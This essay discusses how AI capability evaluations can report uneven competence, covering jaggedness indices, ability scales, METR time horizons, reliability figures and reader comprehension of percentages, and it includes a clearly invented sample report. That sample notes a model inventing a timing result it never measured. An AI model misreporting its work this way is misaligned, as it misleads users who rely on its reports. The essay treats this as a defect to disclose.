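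In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position that fits much of this record. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. But they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Epoch AI quotes a similar remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict but more useful only as fast as doubters predict.

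The revenue figures count against the second half of that remark. By Epoch AI's estimate, the leading labs' annualized revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, faster than even the optimists expected, and customers rarely pay that much for something they don't use. But firms can buy a tool long before they reorganize their work around it, so sales may grow years before any effect on productivity or jobs appears. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could therefore be right about those effects even if the models improve faster than anyone has forecast. This makes their view much harder to refute or support with single examples of what a model can or can't do, such as proving a new theorem or failing to run a timer.

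## How evaluators can report uneven competence

Epoch AI condenses many benchmark results into one number, its Capabilities Index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. An index can rank models correctly without helping an employer judge whether any of them can do the job.

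An average success rate can also hide uneven competence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's research and where their performance is uneven. Udinmwen (2026) gives some of the results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, and 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. These rates average 50%. A manager who saw only that figure would trust the agents too little with monitoring and far too much with inference code.

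### Profiles measured against people

Morris and colleagues propose reporting each skill by how far the model is from the human average. For each task they take the model's score x, the human mean μ and the human standard deviation σ, and compute

z = (x − μ) / σ.

They then clip the result at a limit, which is 3 in their example, so that no task counts for more than 3 or less than −3. Without the limit, one vastly superhuman result could swamp everything else. The clipped scores together form the model's *jaggedness profile*. The *jaggedness index* is their standard deviation,

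J = √( Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N ),

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the clipped scores.

Their worked example uses AIME, a 15-problem American competition for strong high school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles.

| Test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (math) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20, so z = 1.99 | 14.25, so z = 2.29 |
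| ARC-AGI-1 (visual reasoning) | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41%, so z = −1.02 | 75%, so z = 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between the two scores. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because Gemini improved much more at the puzzles than at math, where it was already strong. Morris and colleagues describe the newer model as smoother.

They offer the example as an illustration and don't endorse these two tests. Still, it shows how much the index depends on choices that a reader of the final number can't see, such as the human reference group. The math score compares Gemini with people whom Morris and colleagues count as experts, and the puzzle score compares it with people in general. Most adults would solve few or no AIME problems, so both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in math if they were compared with adults in general. The indexes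 would then be 2.01 and 1.26, more than a third higher, with no change in either model.

Each test also has a maximum score. Solving all 15 AIME problems gives a z of 2.50, and a perfect score on the puzzles gives 1.57. A model with perfect scores on both tests would therefore have an index of 0.47, as if it were weak at visual reasoning. Even a model that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis could not score above 2.50 in math.

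The choice of tasks affects the index most. Suppose someone added clock reading, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 3 standard deviations below the human average. Its index would rise from 0.91 to 2.19, and it would look more jagged than its predecessor did on the original two tests. Changes in the index are meaningful only if the tasks and the human comparison group stay the same, and evaluators should publish the whole profile alongside the index.

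Morris and colleagues also distinguish a model's profile on benchmarks from the one its users experience. The two can differ because users write worse prompts than testers, or because the product lacks a tool. In the timer clip, the product lacked a tool, which a profile of the model alone would not have revealed.

### Scales that predict success on new tasks

A model's test score can fall just because someone made the test harder. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to measure ability independently of the mix of questions. Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* lists the final version, which *Nature* published in April 2026.

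The researchers wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands of a particular skill or kind of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences or understanding of other people's minds. The ratings run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people. To find a model's ability on one rubric, the researchers take the questions on which no other demand is rated higher, plot how often the model succeeds at each level, and fit a curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

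Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability score of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences, and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If someone added 500 copies of the 699 hardest questions to the test, its accuracy would drop below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3. Reporting ability scores could clear up some disputes about whether models can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second test demands more.

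The ratings also help predict which individual questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose score of 79.8% on an AIME benchmark can't be used to tell how it would do on a particular easy or hard problem. They instead train a simple statistical program on a model's past results and the ratings of each question. They then measure how often the program gives a the higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, with both chosen at random. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and so does using the model's average score, which is the same for every question. Across 15 models, the program achieved 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks.

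Microsoft describes the result as about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o on unfamiliar tasks. This may be a mistake, because the 2025 version gives GPT-4o 0.88 on the measure above for familiar tasks and 0.85 for new ones. Neither number is the share of predictions that were correct.

The method has two limits when applied to errors on tasks people find easy. It uses only text questions, so it can't rate a picture of a clock. Its rubrics also describe what people would recognize as demanding, so the car wash question would probably get low ratings on most scales, and a reader comparing them with a strong model's abilities would expect the model to succeed. Ability scales are a good replacement for an average, but a report still needs to list known errors that the scales fail to predict.

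### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that it does this because agents seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with any single step. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

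A model's time horizons at different success rates can be far apart. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would heavily affect the result. The half-minute figure is an extrapolation, but it suggests that a model with a two-hour horizon can do very little work reliably without anyone checking it.

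More recent values are much higher and much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally. METR has few tasks that long and often had to guess how long they would take a person. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

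METR also corrects several common misreadings. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster. Those people are contractors who have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire and probably less for a regular employee. Nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

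Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Estimates of how fast horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human completion times, as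 large as the usual difference between two people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizons with company data on real work. At 80% success, Naam puts the September 2026 frontier at 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one inside Google (about 9 minutes). Naam's 26.7 hours is extrapolated from Epoch AI's index, not measured by METR, and is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its own tasks, so the ratios could be badly off. METR's warnings about messy work would still lead one to expect a gap in this direction.

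METR has since broadened its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon in hours is poorly suited to expressing either result, which is a good reason to report judgment separately.

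### Peak performance and reliability as separate figures

If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of succeeding ten times in a row. The chance that all ten attempts fail is one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰), so the agent is almost certain to succeed at least once. A user who needs every answer to be right faces the 35% chance, but a user with an automatic checker needs only one success, because the checker can identify it.

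The success rate on single attempts isn't enough to calculate either figure, because real attempts are seldom independent. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table compares that pattern with simpler ones, assuming that GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at a mixed task, and that it would keep succeeding or failing at the other tasks over ten attempts.

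| Pattern | One attempt | Ten out of ten | At least one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | 35% | Over 99.99% |
| Always succeeds at 90% of tasks, never at the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5 near its horizon | 50% | 33% | 67% |

Someone who assumed that repeated attempts at a task were independent would wrongly expect GPT-5 to be very bad at repeating a success and almost certain to succeed eventually. To avoid both errors, evaluators can run each task several times and report the share of tasks the model completes every time and the share it completes at least once. The first figure is especially worth reporting because Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy.

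### How official reports word unevenness

In one sentence, Stanford HAI pairs the 2025 Olympiad gold with the remark that models "still can't reliably tell time". The sentence is memorable, but it combines results from two systems. Google's Gemini Deep Think earned the gold, while GPT-5.4 had the best clock score. Since that was the highest score of any model compared, the contrast probably holds for both systems, but the sentence would be safer if it named them.

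The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, calls AI capabilities "jagged" because leading systems do well at difficult problems but fail at some that seem simple. It also says coding agents can reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. "Reliably" should come with a success rate. METR's 80% horizons, the task lengths at which it estimates agents succeed 80% of the time, were close to half an hour in the second half of 2025, and most people wouldn't call an agent that fails one time in five reliable.

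The UK AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 gave success rates for cybersecurity tasks by level of human experience. Models had a success rate of about half on apprentice-level tasks, and only the newest models completed any expert-level tasks. Readers can see the field, the human comparison and the rate, but they have to look further to learn whether "half" refers to tasks or attempts.

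### How readers understand the numbers

People misread percentages in other fields too. In 2005, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. New York was the only city where a majority chose the meteorologists' meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow. In the four European cities, people preferred the interpretation that it would rain for 30% of the day. Readers need to know what a percentage is a percentage of, and the term "50% time horizon" leaves that out.

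An evaluator who writes that a model "usually" succeeds should add a number, such as "about 82 times in 100", because readers can misjudge what probability the word means. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives phrases such as "very likely" fixed numerical meanings, but Budescu and colleagues (2014) found in 24 countries that people took these phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers were printed beside the words.

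Frequencies can mislead readers when their denominators differ. In a 1997 experiment by Yamagishi, people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read that it kills about 24 out of 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high. Readers could make the same mistake with a report that gives one error rate per 100 attempts and another per 10,000.

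Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with almost 5,800 people in total. Numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. Evaluators who worry about losing trust therefore have good reason to print "5.3 to 66 hours" rather than say that the estimate is rough.

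None of these experiments used a report on AI capability. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness profiles to help users decide when to trust a model, but they do not test this and concede that profiles might confuse people. Researchers could easily test it by showing some participants a single score and others a profile, asking everyone to predict which of 20 new tasks the model will manage, and comparing the predictions with the results. A further condition could use the neutral label that reduced overuse in Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment.

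### A sample report

The model below and all its figures are invented.

**Larkspur 3 Pro: results for November 2026**

Larkspur 3 Pro succeeds at repairing software almost as often as professional programmers do, but it reads clocks far worse than most adults. About 10 in 100 of its airline rebookings go wrong, so a person should check them.

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Version and tier | Larkspur 3 Pro, release of 4 November 2026, paid chat app. The free app and voice mode run a smaller model, to which these figures do not apply. |
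| Test dates | 9–13 November 2026 |
| Settings | App defaults, with thinking on and code tools available. No timer tool. |
| Tasks | 200 of each kind, unpublished, with ten attempts at each |
| Best setup | Prompts that specialists refined for two weeks. For software, up to 20 attempts, with automatic tests to choose among them. |

| Task | Human reference group | People | One attempt | All ten succeed | At least one of ten | Best setup |
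|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair an unfamiliar program | Professional programmers | 71% | 64% | 38% | 83% | 91% |
| Rebook a passenger under an airline's rules | Trained service staff | 94% | 90% | 61% | 99% | 95% |
| Answer everyday questions with an unstated condition | Adults | 88% | 82% | 60% | 94% | 90% |
| Read an analog clock to the minute | Adults | 91% | 48% | 22% | 74% | 57% |

*Margin of error:* chance could shift any of the model's figures by up to about 7 percentage points.

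The model is known to make errors on some easy tasks. It often mixes up the hands of a clock, and when a user asked it to time an activity, it invented a duration in 18 of 20 tries.

Neither the clock errors nor the invented durations lower the measured results for software or rebooking. But the clock errors rule the model out for work that involves reading dials. The invented durations show that the model sometimes reports things it has not measured, and the testers do not know how often it does so in other tasks.

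The column for one attempt at default settings comes before the column for the best setup because it shows the performance customers get. In the rebooking row, 61% of tasks succeeded all ten times, compared with the 35% expected if attempts were independent. The failures must be concentrated in certain kinds of booking, which the airline could identify and leave to its staff.

### Answering a viral error

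A company or journalist who wants to respond to a clip can follow six steps.

1. **Identify the model.** Record the product, tier, date and settings, and ask the company which model answered. If nobody can find out, the answer to the clip should include that.
2. **Repeat the test.** Ask the same question at least 20 times in new conversations. Even 20 successes leave room for a failure rate of up to 14%, so a clean result doesn't prove that the clip was a fluke or a fake.
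3. **Vary the wording.** Try several phrasings, and add a version in which the opposite answer is correct. A model that always recommends driving should not pass.
4. **Test people.** Give the question to people under the same conditions. More than a quarter of Opper's respondents got the car wash question wrong, which few of those who laughed at the chatbots would have guessed.
5. **Try the frontier.** Put the question to the strongest available models at their highest settings, including those of other companies.
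6. **Report all of it.** Publish every answer, with the failures and the successes, and decide on the number of runs before starting.

For a hypothetical clip, evaluators might write: "The free voice app made up a time in 17 of 20 tries on 3 May. The company's best text model did so in 2 of 20 and otherwise said it had no timer. All 50 adults we asked to time a run without a watch said they couldn't." These results confirm the defect and show that it is much rarer in the better model and that people find the right answer easy.

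### Complexity and excuses

Few members of the public will read a table with seven columns, but they don't need to if the two sentences at the top are accurate and the table is there for anyone who wants to check them. The summary also doesn't need to make AI sound human. In the diagram experiment, Anthis and colleagues suspected that people could tolerate strange errors as long as the pattern was clear, and "good at software, bad at clocks" is a clear pattern. Only a test could show whether readers would remember it better than a funny clip.

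The more serious worry is that companies will use caveats to excuse bad products. It may be true that an error came from an old model, but the company chose to offer that model to the customer who got the wrong answer. Knowing which tier produced an error limits what evaluators can infer from it about other systems, but the company is just as responsible for the system it sold. The entry for a known error should therefore include how often it happens and, once it is fixed, the date of the fix and the result of rerunning the same test.

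Reports must include caveats for successes as well as failures. A company that blames a failure on the settings should also publish the settings, the number of attempts and the human help behind its best results. OpenAI, for example, disclosed how many open problems its model had attempted.
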